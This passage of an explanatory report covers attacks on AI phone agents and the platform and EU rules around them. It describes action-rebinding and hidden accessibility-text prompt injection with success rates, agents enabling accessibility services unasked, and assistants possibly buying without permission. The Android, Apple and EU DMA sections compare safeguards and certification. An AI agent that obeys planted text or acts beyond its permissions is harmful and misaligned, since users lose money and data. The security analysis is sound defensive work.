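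Android permits each step of the attack. The app in front may open another app with an Android Intent, and the system delivers a tap to whatever is at the tapped coordinates when the tap arrives. The attacker's app needs no permission of its own to buy, send or delete anything, because the agent's tap supplies that authority.

The researchers tested six open-source agents on 15 harmful tasks, including taking a photo, sending a text message, uninstalling an app and making a purchase. Five agents used Qwen3-VL-Plus, and AutoGLM used its own model. The attack succeeded on at least 10 tasks with every agent, and on all 15 with Mobile-Agent-v3 and Droidrun. Qian and colleagues also report a 100% success rate for redirecting a single tap. Their table of tasks shows only whether each attack worked, which is not enough to calculate a lower bound like the one above.

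They describe the attacking app as having no dangerous permissions, although some of the longer attacks use notifications, and one scanner, MobSF, flagged the notification permission as dangerous. None of the 67 malware engines on VirusTotal flagged the app. Its code only opens another app, which many legitimate apps also do.

A confirmation dialog was much less effective when the attacker prepared the agent for it. The agents approved a request to delete files in 1 of 60 trials when they had first seen an unrelated screen, and in 34 of 60 when the attacker's app had first announced that its cache was full and needed clearing. The paper's introduction describes this as a rise from 0% to 100%, but only AutoGLM changed that much. Three of the six agents approved the deletion in four or fewer of their ten trials with the cache message.

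Attacks with several steps exploit an agent's tendency to go back and try again when it lands in the wrong app. Each retry gives the attacker another tap to redirect. In the team's tests, restricting the agent to approved apps helped the attacker, because the agent treated the unexpected app as an error and quickly returned to the attacker's app.

Extra reasoning can also help the attacker. If a safety check takes *d* seconds between the observation and the tap, the gap grows from *W* to *W* + *d*. Qian and colleagues make this point about forced reasoning delays, although they timed different agents rather than one agent with and without a delay. An agent can avoid widening the gap by looking at the screen again after the check.

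In one variation, the attacker's app simply opened Android's accessibility settings, and agents often enabled the accessibility service for that app, apparently assuming the app needed it. Android puts this switch several menus deep so that people have to choose it deliberately. Once enabled, the service would give the app the access that Zhang's fake login page requires.

### Text that only the agent receives

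Accessibility features also carry information in the opposite direction, from an app to the agent. A screen reader cannot describe a button that shows only a picture unless the app supplies a label. Android therefore provides an accessibility tree, a structured list of the elements on a screen with their text, descriptions and positions. Many agents rely on the tree because processing it takes less computation and is more reliable than processing an image. The app supplies much of the tree's content and can include text that it never displays.

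*Not an A11y*, a paper from Radboud University in the Netherlands, tested this with an app built for the purpose. The user saw harmless text, while the accessibility tree contained an additional instruction to open Settings, find the phone's build number and report it. The app broke no rule, since Android lets developers describe their own interfaces.

The team planted similar instructions in notifications, overlays, web pages, calendar entries, notes and contacts. The attacker in this setup controls some of the content the agent reads but cannot change the user's request, the model or the agent's code. The attacker needs no permission on the phone to control a web page or a calendar entry.

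The researchers ran 420 trials on Samsung phones, 340 with the MobileRun framework and 80 with Mobile-Use. Both frameworks used two open-weight models, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6. The results differed widely:

| Framework and model | Attack success rate, all attacks | Attack success rate, hidden text |
|---|---|---|
| MobileRun, Gemma 4 | 82% | 95% |
| MobileRun, Qwen3.6 | 54% | 65% |
| Mobile-Use, Gemma 4 | 75% | 80% |
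| Mobile-Use, Qwen3.6 | 15% | 40% |

MobileRun's overall figures include an attack that altered the framework's stored guidance for operating an app. The attack succeeded in every trial and has no equivalent in Mobile-Use. On the eight attacks that both frameworks faced, MobileRun's rates fall to 80% and about 49%, still well above Mobile-Use with Qwen3.6.

The framework seems to matter as well as the model. With Qwen3.6, an instruction hidden in a grocery list succeeded in 18 of 20 trials on MobileRun and in none of five on Mobile-Use. However, each combination had only five trials, and the team varied the planted wording slightly between set-ups. By the same calculation as before, five successes in five trials give a lower bound of only about 55% on the success rate.

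In the hidden-text test, even the best combination, Mobile-Use with Qwen3.6, completed the attacker's task in two of five trials and took at least one unauthorized step in four. A failed attempt to read a build number is harmless, but in another app the first unauthorized step could reveal or change something even if the agent never completed the attacker's task.

Giving an agent a screenshot as well as the screen's text offers little protection unless something compares the two. When the Radboud team added screenshots, which don't show the hidden instruction, to MobileRun with Gemma 4, the attack's overall success rate fell from 89% to 62% in the mode that plans before acting but rose from 85% to 90% in the direct mode. Liu and colleagues had seen a similar problem in tests on stored screens, where misleading text appeared in both the text and the image. GPT-4o followed it in 29% of cases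 when it received only the text and in 44% when it also received the image.

### Defences

Of the four teams, only Liu and colleagues tried to make an agent more resistant to attack. They fine-tuned a small version of Qwen2.5-VL on phone tasks, which made it more capable but raised the rate at which planted text misled it from 28% to 46%. Adding attacks to the training examples lowered the rate to 33%, still above the original 28%. But the model chose the correct action under attack more often than before, in 30% of cases instead of 23%.

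Zhang's team mostly proposes fixes to the surrounding program. Screenshots can go directly to the computer instead of through a shared file, and the agent can restrict which apps receive its typing. Raising a screenshot's contrast may reveal or wash out faint text, but this gives only partial protection. The researchers see no complete software fix for the hidden corners and call masking them a workaround. Masking seems reasonable, since the agent loses only pixels that the user can't see either.

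Asking the user to confirm sensitive actions is less reliable if the model decides which actions are sensitive, because text that misleads the model can also cause it to skip the confirmation. Open-AutoGLM works this way, according to the security news site The Hacker News. Zhang's team wants the decision to depend on what the action does, which a mediation layer should check.

The obvious defence against action rebinding is to recheck the screen before acting. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) proposes that a desktop agent take a fresh screenshot just before each action and stop if the screen has changed unexpectedly. The comparison has to ignore blinking cursors and clocks, and it must be quick, or the screen could change again before the agent acts. Zhang's team suggests comparing the foreground app before and after each action, but the check after the action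 comes too late if a tap has already completed a purchase.

Checking the screen again just before tapping can cut the gap between check and tap from seconds to a fraction of a second, but cannot eliminate it. Qian and colleagues point out that agents have no way to tie a tap to a particular app. If Android let them do this, it could discard the tap when a different app was in front.

The Radboud team recommends labelling every piece of text with the app it came from and whether the user could see it, and checking each switch to another app against the user's request. For example, an agent asked to summarize a grocery list would have little reason to open Settings. The team has not tested these measures.

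### Outside the laboratory

All four studies used test accounts, emulators or phones that the researchers controlled, and most of the agents came from open-source projects aimed at developers. Zhang told The Hacker News that his team had no evidence of anyone using its techniques outside a controlled setting, and that the team had written privately to the maintainers and received no reply. The site checked the code itself and found the weaknesses on the main branches of all five frameworks as of 17 July 2026, though the maintainers may have fixed them since. None of the five projects had published a security policy explaining where to report such problems.

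Zhang's team did not test built-in commercial assistants such as Samsung's Bixby and Xiaomi's XiaoAi, which could be more or less vulnerable because they have different privileges and may have undocumented defences. An assistant that runs on the phone does not need the debugging interface, so an attacker could not reach a connected computer in the same way. The delay between looking and tapping is harder to avoid for any assistant that operates apps through the screen. A separate virtual display might stop incoming calls from interfering with the agent, though a malicious app was able to draw on the one Doubao uses.

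Newer models may resist planted instructions better, as the difference between Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6 suggests. Better judgement would help less against action rebinding, because the agent's decision fits the screen it observed. A faster model would help more, but even the shortest average gap between observation and action in the tests was over four seconds, and an app can open another in far less time.

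## How Android and iOS let an assistant act inside other apps

The agents in those experiments operated apps through a debugging interface or an accessibility service, both of which Google built for other purposes. Android now also has two interfaces designed for assistants. With AppFunctions, an app's developer declares functions that an assistant can call. With Computer Control, an assistant operates the app's screen, and the developer doesn't have to do anything. Google's *Connect your app to the Android intelligence system* describes the developer as "fully in control" of the first and the phone's preloaded assistant as in control of the second.

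### Declaring and calling a function

The developer of an Android to-do app can let assistants create tasks in it by marking a function in the app's code as open to them and describing it in plain language, according to Google's *Overview of AppFunctions*. Google's example function, createTask, requires a title and can also take a due time and a location. A software library uses this information to generate a file listing the app's functions, and Android adds them to an index on the phone.

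When a user says "Remind me to pick up my package at work today at 5 PM", the assistant searches the index for suitable functions and receives their descriptions and parameters. It can also check with Android whether a function is enabled, because an app can disable one temporarily. The model then picks createTask and fills in the title, time and place. Android passes the call to the to-do app, which creates the task and returns a result. Google compares this to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting language models to tools on servers, except that the functions run on the phone.

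Two permissions control an assistant's access to app functions. The app protects its function service with BIND_APP_FUNCTION_SERVICE, which allows only a system process to connect to it, according to CommonsWare's *App Functions and the Android 16 DP1 Musings* (2024). The assistant needs EXECUTE_APP_FUNCTIONS to find or call functions in other apps. Android grants this permission only to authorized system assistants, which Google's *android.app.appfunctions* describes as "trusted, system-privileged applications". Any other app can call only the functions it declares itself.

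AppFunctions requires Android 16 or later and is still a preview. Any developer can declare functions, but opening them to Google's assistant, Gemini, means joining a separate developer programme, and until the developer publishes the app there, only its listed testers can use them. Some partners' apps are past the testing stage. *The Intelligent OS* (McCullough, 2026) gives the example of a Galaxy S26 owner who asks Gemini for pictures of a cat from Samsung Gallery and sees them inside the Gemini app. Gemini could already use functions in calendar, notes and task apps on phones from several makers, too.

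### What Android checks and records

In March 2026, a developer writing as utzcoz read Android's source code to trace what happens when an assistant calls a function in another app. Android first confirms that the caller is the app it claims to be. It then checks whether an employer's policy forbids the call, whether the assistant holds the EXECUTE_APP_FUNCTIONS permission and has access to the target app, and whether the function is enabled. Android starts the target app's service only after these checks pass.

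Google's documentation describes EXECUTE_APP_FUNCTIONS as a privileged permission, while utzcoz found that it is a normal permission combined with a list of approved assistants. Each entry on the list pairs an app's name with its signing certificate, so an impostor using the same name would be rejected. In either case, ordinary apps can't use the permission in practice.

Android also stores access separately for each pair of assistant and target app. The user can allow or deny access for each pair, but the phone's software can come with some access already granted, so an assistant may have access to an app without the user ever having approved it.

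None of these checks uses the values in the call, so Android treats a reminder for 5 p.m. the same as one for 5 a.m. The sequence also includes no step where the user approves an individual call. If a function needs the user's confirmation, the assistant or the target app has to request it.

After an assistant calls a function in another app, Android records the assistant, the target app, the time and the duration. It also stores a label for what started the call (a user's query, a schedule or something else), an identifier that groups related calls, and a link to the conversation. It keeps these records for seven days. The fields that utzcoz lists do not include the function's name, parameters or result. Someone investigating a wrong payment could see that the assistant contacted the bank's app at 14:03, but would need the conversation or the bank's records to find the amount. The label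 is weak evidence of what started the call, because it comes from the request that the assistant composed.

Until recently, Android told the target app which assistant was calling. From Android 17 (codenamed Cinnamon Bun), the name is blank and the signing details are unknown, because Google wants functions to behave the same way for every caller. A bank can still infer that an assistant is calling, since people use the app's screen, but it cannot give a less trusted assistant a lower limit. China's notice of November 2026, by contrast, calls for agents to carry an identity code.

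### Operating the screen through Computer Control

Computer Control gives an assistant much of what the Doubao assistant had, but only for a limited session. According to Google's *Android Computer Control*, the phone's maker must preload the assistant, which must also hold the privileged permission ACCESS_COMPUTER_CONTROL. The assistant requests a session from Android and names up to six target apps, which it will use one after another. Android then shows a dialog where the user can allow or refuse the automation of those apps.

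If the user agrees, Android runs the apps on a virtual display in the background. The assistant repeatedly takes a screenshot, decides what to do and sends a tap, a swipe or some text. It can hand control to the user, for example to confirm a transaction, and the user can take over at any time.

Google's guide allows one active session at a time, whereas the code that utzcoz read allowed up to five. Google may have changed the limit or may apply a stricter one than the one in the code. The dialog in that code offers "Allow", "Don't Allow" and "Always Allow". Users who choose "Always Allow" are not asked again in later sessions.

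Several restrictions in the code address weaknesses described earlier. The assistant cannot open Android's permission screens during a session, so it can't press "Allow" for itself. It also cannot start a session while the phone is locked. The consent dialog ignores taps when another app has drawn over it, which makes it harder to trick the user into agreeing.

A strict mode also allows only the session's target apps on the virtual display. This should stop action rebinding from a notes app to a shopping app, unless the shopping app is also a target. Strict mode is a setting in the code, and without it Android blocks only the permission screens.

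Android waits two seconds after the assistant's last tap, or three after it opens an app, and then signals to the assistant that the screen has settled. This timer, which the code marks as temporary, does not check the screen. If the page changes after the signal, a tap meant for the old page can still land on the new one.

Google also limits which apps Gemini can automate. In *Google's hidden list of 134 apps that support Gemini task automation*, Siddiqui (2026) found a list of these apps that Google's servers send to phones. On 12 November 2026, it had 134 entries, of which 114 were apps for the stable version of Android 17 QPR2, an update to Android 17, and 20 were test entries for an experimental version. Each entry includes the app's signing certificate, so a counterfeit like the fake WeChat that fooled the Doubao assistant would not qualify.

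### One transfer through both routes

Suppose a user asks an assistant to send 50 euros to Anna Weber, and the bank's app supports both routes. (This is a thought experiment, since Google advises against using Gemini's screen automation for tasks that involve sensitive information.)

For AppFunctions, the bank might declare a function called sendMoney that takes a saved payee, an amount and a currency. The assistant calls it with Anna Weber, 50.00 and EUR. Android delivers the call without checking these values, but a mediation layer between the model and the bank can compare each one with what the user asked for. Comparing the amounts would catch a call that sends 500 instead of 50. The bank's own code can also refuse a payee who is not on the customer's list, or open a confirmation page.

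With Computer Control, the assistant opens the bank's app on the virtual display, taps "Transfer", chooses Anna from a list, types "50", and taps "Continue" and "Confirm". Only the last tap moves money. It lands at the same coordinates whether the amount is 50 or 500 and whether the payee is Anna Weber or Anna Wagner, so a mediation layer has to record the earlier steps or read the details from the confirmation page, and then ensure that the page doesn't change before the tap.

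| | AppFunctions | Computer Control |
|---|---|---|
| What a mediation layer receives | Payee, amount and currency as separate values | Coordinates or typed text, with a screenshot |
| What Android checks | The assistant's identity, its access to the bank's app, and whether the function is enabled | The assistant's permission, the user's consent, and whether the bank's app is a target |
| How to enforce a 50-euro limit | Compare one number | Interpret the page and recheck it before the tap |
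| What the bank can restrict | The available functions and the values they accept | Only what its screens restrict for everyone |
| What the user can watch | Nothing, unless the assistant or the bank shows it | The virtual display |

A typed call can be well formed and still be wrong. The model might pick Anna Wagner when the user says only "Anna" and means someone else, or it might take an account number from a fraudulent email. Types also help less when a parameter contains free text. One of Google's examples is a music function whose only parameter is a description of the playlist, so a program that checks this call still has to interpret language.

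The model also receives outside text in the descriptions that help it choose a function. The app's developer writes these descriptions and can add guidance on how to combine the app's functions. A dishonest developer could presumably use this text to steer the assistant.

### Google's safeguards for Gemini

Google's *Android’s Agentic Future* describes the company's protections for Gemini on Android. Some are restrictions in the operating system, others describe how Google wants Gemini to behave, and a few had not shipped when Google published the post.

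| Safeguard | Status | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini can reach only apps that the user allows | In use; separate settings for each app announced | Android's consent dialog and limits on target apps |
| Gemini asks before making a purchase | In use | Gemini's designed behaviour |
| The user can watch a task, and a notification stays on screen while it runs | In use | Android's virtual display and the phone's interface |
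| The Privacy Dashboard shows which assistants used which apps in the last 24 hours | Announced; a related page appeared in a test version | Android's records |
| New defences against prompt injection | Announced, in development | Google gave few details |

The first protection gives users only coarse control. Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps*, as it stood in June 2026, described a single setting for screen automation with three options: always allow, ask every time or do not allow. Users could not set it to let Gemini order groceries but never book a taxi. The announced settings would allow that distinction.

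Purchase confirmation, by contrast, depends on Gemini recognizing that it is about to buy something. Google says it designed Gemini to require confirmation, but its help page lists "Completing a purchase or ordering something without your permission" among possible mistakes. The page also says that Gemini "aims" to ask before it sends a message to a driver or changes a delivery address. Planted text that misleads Gemini about what a button does might therefore also keep it from asking for confirmation.

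Gemini behaved as intended when Siddiqui asked it to order food through the Indian delivery app Zomato. It found the restaurant, chose the dish and portion size, filled the basket and stopped for him to pay. One successful order does not show how often Gemini stops when it should, especially when someone is trying to deceive it.

The activity history is closer to release than the injection defences. Mehta and AssembleDebug (2026), in *Android 17 QPR2 Beta 4 puts AI agents under supervision*, reported a new section in Android's settings for tracking agents, including those from other companies. The history can help a user discover an unwanted order only after Gemini has placed it.

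Google leaves much of the checking to the user. Its help page calls monitoring "the most important way to protect against risk" and says users are responsible for what Gemini does, including unexpected purchases. Expecting users to monitor Gemini is hard to reconcile with a feature that works in the background so that they can do something else.

### What the safeguards leave open

Google's guide to Computer Control gives the example request "Order a small tea for pickup at my favorite cafe". Once the user has allowed the café's app, Android does not check how many teas are in the basket. Google says it designed Gemini to stick to actions relevant to the task, but warns that Gemini may still add the wrong quantity. The user can catch the error at checkout if Gemini stops for confirmation and the user reads the order.

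Data can also travel from one permitted app to another. In an example from Google, a user asks the assistant to find the noodle recipe in Lisa's email and add the ingredients to a shopping list. The assistant calls a search function in the email app, extracts the ingredients, and calls a function in the shopping app to add them. Android checks each call separately, and both are legitimate.

Now suppose an email contains a hidden instruction to add the user's home address to a shared list. The assistant could make the same two calls, and Android would allow them for the same reasons. The log can group the calls under one conversation, but it does not track which words came from the email or prevent them from reaching the list. A Computer Control session with several target apps has the same problem, because the assistant reads one app's screen and types into another's.

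The assistant's maker may also receive data, including screenshots of the app that people then review. Android Authority's *Gemini gets one step closer to controlling other apps* describes a notice in a test version of the Google app, which said that trained reviewers look at screenshots from automated tasks if the user has turned on a setting called Keep Activity.

An app's developer has little control over whether an assistant can operate the app. Google's guide tells developers that an assistant can automate their apps without any changes to the code, which McCullough presents as an advantage. The guide describes no step at which developers agree or refuse. They have more control with ByteDance's second Doubao phone, where they can refuse automation or keep the assistant off certain pages. On Android, Google's list determines which apps an assistant can automate. Siddiqui found that the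 list included Zomato but not its rival Swiggy, which Gemini could not operate.

When Gemini can complete a task through a connected app, it does so instead of using the screen, which makes its actions easier to check. According to Google's help page, screen automation won't work on apps that are available as connected apps. A bank or shop that declares its app's functions and connects them to Gemini may therefore gain some control over how Gemini uses the app.

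### App Intents and Siri

Apple's equivalent of AppFunctions is App Intents. An app intent is an action that a developer declares for Siri and other system features to use. It is unrelated to an Android Intent.

In *Secure your app*, a session at its 2026 developer conference, Apple explained how these actions work with Siri's language model. When a developer bases an action on one of Apple's predefined schemas, such as the one for deleting photos, Siri's model receives the action as a tool and decides when to call it and with what parameters.

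Apple distinguishes two effects of an injected instruction. In data poisoning, the right action receives the wrong values. For example, a message meant for the user's mother goes to an attacker. In action poisoning, the model takes a different action. For example, a request to summarize an email leads Siri to open a web page that receives the email's text. Apple says preventing indirect prompt injection is an active research area and advises developers to limit the damage.

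One of Apple's defences is a risk check after the model chooses an action and before the action runs. Each schema carries Apple's internal information about side effects, such as deleting something, sending data out or changing shared content. The system combines this with the current situation to estimate the risk. If the risk is high, it asks the user to confirm, and the action doesn't run if the user declines. A separate component decides whether to ask, so the user can still get a confirmation request when malicious text leads the model to choose to delete photos.

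Even a kitchen timer can help an attacker. A planted instruction could make the model write another instruction into the timer's label, which the model would read when the user later asks Siri to list the timers. Apple therefore asks the user to confirm timer actions when the circumstances make them risky.

Developers cannot rely on Siri to ask the user for confirmation every time. An Apple engineer's forum answer, *Structuring Multi-Step Confirmations and Disambiguation in Siri Voice UX*, says only that Siri "may automatically confirm" actions with side effects when the developer uses a schema. Developers who use no schema, or who always want a confirmation, have to add one themselves, and Apple's documentation for *requestConfirmation()* describes a ready-made prompt. Another answer, *Guardrails for Siri + App Intents*, says that developers can configure confirmations and authentication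 as well as rely on the system's risk check.

People can talk to Siri while an iPhone is locked, so a thief could use it to trigger any app action that doesn't require authentication. Under Apple's *authenticationPolicy*, a custom action runs without authentication by default, even on a locked phone. An action based on a schema starts with the rule Apple chose for it. The developer can make that rule stricter, but weakening it causes a build error. A careless developer can therefore leave a custom "delete everything" action open to a thief, but can't do the same with the photo-deletion schema if Apple's default requires the phone to be unlocked.

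Apple's Foundation Models framework also lets developers add a mediation layer to agents they build inside their own apps. The developer's code can run before every tool call and stop the call by returning an error. In the tea example, this code asks the user to confirm each order. Apple also recommends marking outside text as untrusted, but warns that an attacker may find wording that overcomes the marking.

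The platforms differ most in which apps their assistants can act in. Apple's session describes Siri acting through actions that an app's developer has declared, so the developer has to do some work before Siri can act in the app. Android's preloaded assistant can also operate apps whose developers have declared nothing. This lets it do more, but many of its actions are harder to check.

Android and iOS also handle confirmation differently. Apple can attach a risk level to an action because it wrote the action's schema. Android's AppFunctions has predefined schemas too, but Google's reference describes them only as well-known function signatures, and Android's sequence of checks includes no comparable risk assessment. Android is stricter about the lock screen in one respect, since it does not allow any Computer Control session to start on a locked phone.

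Apple's check estimates whether a mistake would be serious enough to justify asking the user, but it still doesn't establish that the action matches the user's request. If Siri picks the wrong Anna for a message and the system rates the action as low-risk, the message is sent before anyone can correct it.

### Accessibility services and agents from other developers

Independent developers can't obtain either of Android's two privileged permissions. They could once get around this with an accessibility service, which any app can provide for the user to switch on. Google now forbids agents on its Play app store to work this way.

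Google does not allow an app to use the accessibility interface to initiate, plan and execute actions autonomously. Google's *Preview*, a summary of policy changes, lists 28 January 2026 as the rule's effective date and presents it as a clarification of existing rules. Google's reasons are that such an app can change settings without permission, get around privacy controls and act without the user's knowledge. In the action rebinding experiments, agents did switch on powerful settings that nobody had asked for.

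Google's *Use of the AccessibilityService API* still allows an app to follow a script that a person wrote in advance, such as one that performs a set action whenever a given event occurs. The app could press "Skip" each time a certain screen appears, but a language model could not use the API to decide how to order dinner.

Verified tools for people with disabilities are exempt if their autonomous function is meant to help those users. Google looks at an app's primary purpose, so a screen reader or a voice-control system for people with motor impairments can qualify, but a general voice assistant cannot, even if it helps some disabled users. This rule excludes most commercial agents, but it may also deprive some disabled people of a general assistant that would suit them better than a specialist tool.

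The ban is a condition for distributing an app through Google Play. Android itself does not enforce it, so a user who installs an agent from elsewhere can still turn on its accessibility service. The ban also does not make the permitted assistants safer, because a preloaded assistant can misread a screen just as an independent one can.

Without these routes, an independent assistant can still call its own app's functions or connect to a company's online service if the company offers tools there. Unlike Gemini, it cannot use Computer Control to place orders through the apps already on the phone. European regulators are considering whether rivals should get the same access.

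## The European decision on which assistants may control Android apps

On 16 July 2026 the European Commission ordered Google to open eleven Android features to rival assistants, including declared functions and screen automation. It issued the order under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law regulating the largest digital platforms, called gatekeepers. Under Article 6(7), a gatekeeper that controls an operating system must give other companies free access to the same features its own services use. According to the Commission's press release on the decision, *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026), rival assistants have only restricted access to key Android functions, which makes them less attractive to the 60% of EU users who have an Android device.

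In *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe*, a paper for the think tank Bruegel on the draft measures, Scott Morton (2026) explains that access matters because most people carry one phone, so a company whose assistant works badly on it has no other good way to reach them. She compares Gemini's privileges with the payments Google made to phone makers and browsers to be their default search engine. European and American authorities then spent more than a decade trying to undo the resulting monopoly, largely without success.

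The European Commission used a procedure in which it specifies how a gatekeeper must meet a duty it already has. The resulting decision is legally binding, but the procedure does not determine whether Google broke the law and cannot lead to a fine. The Commission opened the case on 27 January 2026, had six months to complete it, and published draft measures on 27 April, according to its *Consultation on the proposed measures for interoperability with Google Android*.

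### Eleven features and their deadlines

The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, a Q&A on the decision, describes the features. Google may require certification for five of them.

| Feature | What a rival assistant can do | Certification |
|---|---|---|
| Home-button press | Start when the user holds down the home button or navigation handle | No |
| Wake words | Respond to its own spoken wake word, even with the display off | No |
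| Central access to app data | Search data that apps keep on the phone and share with assistants | Yes |
| Context-aware intelligence | Use the screen, location and other signals to offer help unprompted | Yes |
| Ambient data | Receive live input from the microphone, camera, screen and speakers | No |
| Structured integration with apps | Call declared functions, including some in Gmail, Calendar and Maps | Yes |
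| Screen automation | Operate apps in a separate virtual window | Yes |
| System integration | Change settings such as brightness or Bluetooth | Yes |
| Android's on-device models | Use models such as Gemini Nano with the same performance as Google's services | No |
| Its own on-device models | Run them with the same hardware resources as Google's models | No |
| Background execution | Keep working when the user is not looking at it | No |

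The Commission counts eleven features in the final text, down from thirteen in the draft, because proactive suggestions now fall under context-aware intelligence and access to Google's own apps falls under structured integration. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis, counts twelve because it treats access to Google's own apps as a separate feature, renamed "features for access to resources". But the Commission uses that name for the group that contains the on-device models and background execution.

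The press release and the questions and answers also give different dates. The press release says that users will start to benefit "as of July 2027", while the questions and answers say that Google must make the changes in Android 18, and by 1 August 2027 at the latest. The deadline is therefore in August, and the Commission expects the first results in July. Google has until Android 19, or 1 August 2028 at the latest, to let several assistants listen for their wake words at the same time.

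Certification mostly limits which assistants can access stored data and take actions. With the user's consent, an uncertified assistant could watch a live image of a shopping basket, but it could not press "Order". Live viewing would still expose a great deal of private information.

The Commission describes structured integration as covering tasks that both the app and the user have chosen to make available, but for screen automation it mentions only the user's consent. Chinese companies and regulators have been arguing over whether screen automation also needs the app's consent since the first Doubao phone.

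### How an assistant gets certified

Google may set conditions for the five restricted features, provided they are objective and non-discriminatory, and it may not add commercial requirements. Wolters Kluwer quotes several of the conditions that the decision allows:

- The assistant must have "advanced reasoning capabilities" that let it interpret what the user wants and act on it autonomously.
- It must be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks".
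- Its developer must keep up with new AI vulnerabilities and have procedures to monitor and assess how well the assistant withstands them.

Google must publish draft terms for consultation by 1 February 2027 and final terms by 1 May, when it must also start accepting applications. Each assessment may take no more than four weeks, so a developer that applies on the first day should have an answer by 29 May, about two months before the deadline for opening the features.

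The Commission says that independent third parties will certify assistants along with Google. These third parties are less independent than this suggests, because Google approves them, as Wolters Kluwer points out. Google can also revoke a certification, and developers can appeal only to a body that Google appoints.

Google can temporarily suspend a certified assistant's access to the restricted features if it has a "consistent body of evidence" that the assistant has engaged in practices that can cause immediate harm to users. Wolters Kluwer objects that the decision lets Google decide what counts as consistent evidence, and that Google's existing tools for disabling harmful apps have a record of false alarms.

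The suspension rule also seems to fit dishonest developers better than vulnerable assistants. If researchers discover that hidden text in an email can make an honest developer's assistant send money, the developer has not obviously engaged in a harmful practice. Google might need to act before anyone exploits the weakness, so it should specify in its final terms whether a serious vulnerability is enough to suspend an assistant.

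### What "adequately hardened" could mean

A tester can check a permission's scope by installing an app that lacks the permission and having it request the protected resource. Android should always refuse a request for the phone's location from an app without location permission, whatever the app has read beforehand. An agent's resistance to attack, however, depends on the exact words it reads, and attackers can always write new ones.

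The decision's wording also doesn't make clear which risks it covers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) includes both attacks on agents and accidental harm from an agent's misaligned actions. *A Safety and Security Framework* (2025) also separates attacks from hazards that need no attacker. The decision's term "hardened" suggests a focus on attacks. If only attacks count, an assistant that resists planted instructions could pass even if it might still send a private file to the wrong person.

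Attack tests are the most direct evidence. If an assistant resists all *n* independent attempts at one kind of attack, the 95% calculation used for Zhang's 20-trial tests can be turned round to give an upper limit on the true success rate *p*:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

After 20 failed attacks, the true success rate could still be as high as about 14%. Testers would need 299 failed attacks in a row to bring that upper estimate below 1%. Even a 1% rate may be too high for an assistant that reads email. If each attempt were independent, an attacker who sent 100 malicious emails would have a 63% chance of at least one success.

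These figures apply only to the attacks the testers tried and the version they tested. In the Radboud experiments, the same model followed planted instructions far more often with one framework than with another. A certificate based on such tests would have to list the model, the surrounding software and the version of each. Developers often change a model on their own servers without updating the app, so Google's terms will also have to specify which changes require a new test.

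Testers could learn more by replacing the assistant's model with a short program that attempts forbidden actions, such as paying a new recipient without confirmation, and checking whether the mediation layer blocks them. The result would not depend on how persuasive an attacker's text is, so the test would be much like checking a permission. But it could not show that the actions the layer allows match the user's intent.

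The conditions on the developer are easier to check because an assessor can ask for written procedures and records of past tests. But a company can follow good procedures and still release a vulnerable assistant.

The word "adequately" also needs a standard. Wolters Kluwer's *All for one and one for none*, on the April draft, contrasts the measures for AI with an earlier decision on Apple, in which the Commission set figures for the speed and delay of a Wi-Fi feature. No comparable unit exists for hardening. One option would be to run the same tests on Gemini and require rivals to do no worse. This would keep Google from demanding more safety than its own assistant provides. Google itself warns that Gemini may buy something without permission. But a weak result for Gemini would lower the standard for everyone.

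### Should Google certify its competitors?

Google responded to the decision in *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans*. The company says that assistants already use Android's capabilities safely because phone makers help to vet them, and argues that the ruling gives outside apps powerful permissions without that safeguard. In a further statement in August, summarized in MLex's *Google warns of privacy threats in EU's move* (2026), Google said that it and phone makers should vet and certify any assistant with access to microphones, cameras, screens and device controls, and should enforce the rules.

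The decision partly meets this demand by letting Google require certification before an assistant can change settings or operate apps. Google's objection is stronger for the live microphone and camera feeds, which are not among the restricted features. For those feeds, Google would have to rely on the user's consent, data-protection law and its general right under the DMA to take strictly necessary measures to protect the system's integrity.

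Deep access can also cause harm without an attacker, as Steve Durbin, who heads the Information Security Forum, argues in SC Media's *In Europe, security has become the price of entry*. He cites the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when a faulty update to security software with deep access to Windows grounded flights and disrupted hospitals. A bad update to a widely used assistant could likewise cause errors on many phones at once.

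The certification scheme contradicts the claim in Daring Fireball's *European Commission* (2026), a blog post that calls the measures "a recipe for disaster", that Google may apply no oversight to rival assistants. Other critics think Google has too much control. Colville's *Google and Apple's Anti-DMA Lobbying Strategy Goes All-in on Security and Privacy* (2026) treats the companies' emphasis on security as a lobbying strategy. Wolters Kluwer notes that the five restricted features are almost exactly the ones that would help a rival most. A strict examiner could keep competitors out, and a vague standard would make unfairness hard to prove.

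The critics' best precedent is the Commission's March 2025 decision requiring Apple to open iOS features to other companies' connected devices. The Commission said that a gatekeeper could not have discretion over which companies benefit from Article 6(7). It also rejected mere distrust of outsiders as a justification, because nobody else can verify whether a gatekeeper trusts a company. According to the Commission, the legislators considered cybersecurity and data protection as grounds for restricting access but settled on system integrity alone. Several of the new conditions for assistants, such as those on the developer's procedures, are hard to separate from trust.

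Wolters Kluwer thinks the Commission most likely now sees agents as a different kind of risk from connected devices. The distinction is reasonable, because an agent can read an email from a stranger and then press buttons in a banking app, while a pair of headphones cannot. That is a reason for certification, but it does not explain why Google should choose who hears appeals against its own decisions.

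EPICENTER's *The DMA Compliance Trap* (2026), written before the final decision, proposed open access at the level of ordinary apps and deeper access only for products certified under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's product-security law. Google would then no longer choose the standard, but the certificate would be of limited use unless it included tests with planted instructions.

Outsiders will also find it harder to check whether Google treats rivals fairly. For wake words, the draft required Google to create or open programming interfaces, which any developer could call and compare with their documentation. The final text requires Google to provide the wake-word ability but leaves it more freedom over how. The Commission also dropped the automatic publication of most of Google's progress reports, so competitors will have less material to support a complaint.

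### The appeal and the next steps

Google has gone to court to challenge both this decision and a separate one on sharing search data, Sood (2026) reported on 29 September in *Google is pushing back against opening up Android AI and Search*. The company argues that Android is already open to other services, according to Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026).

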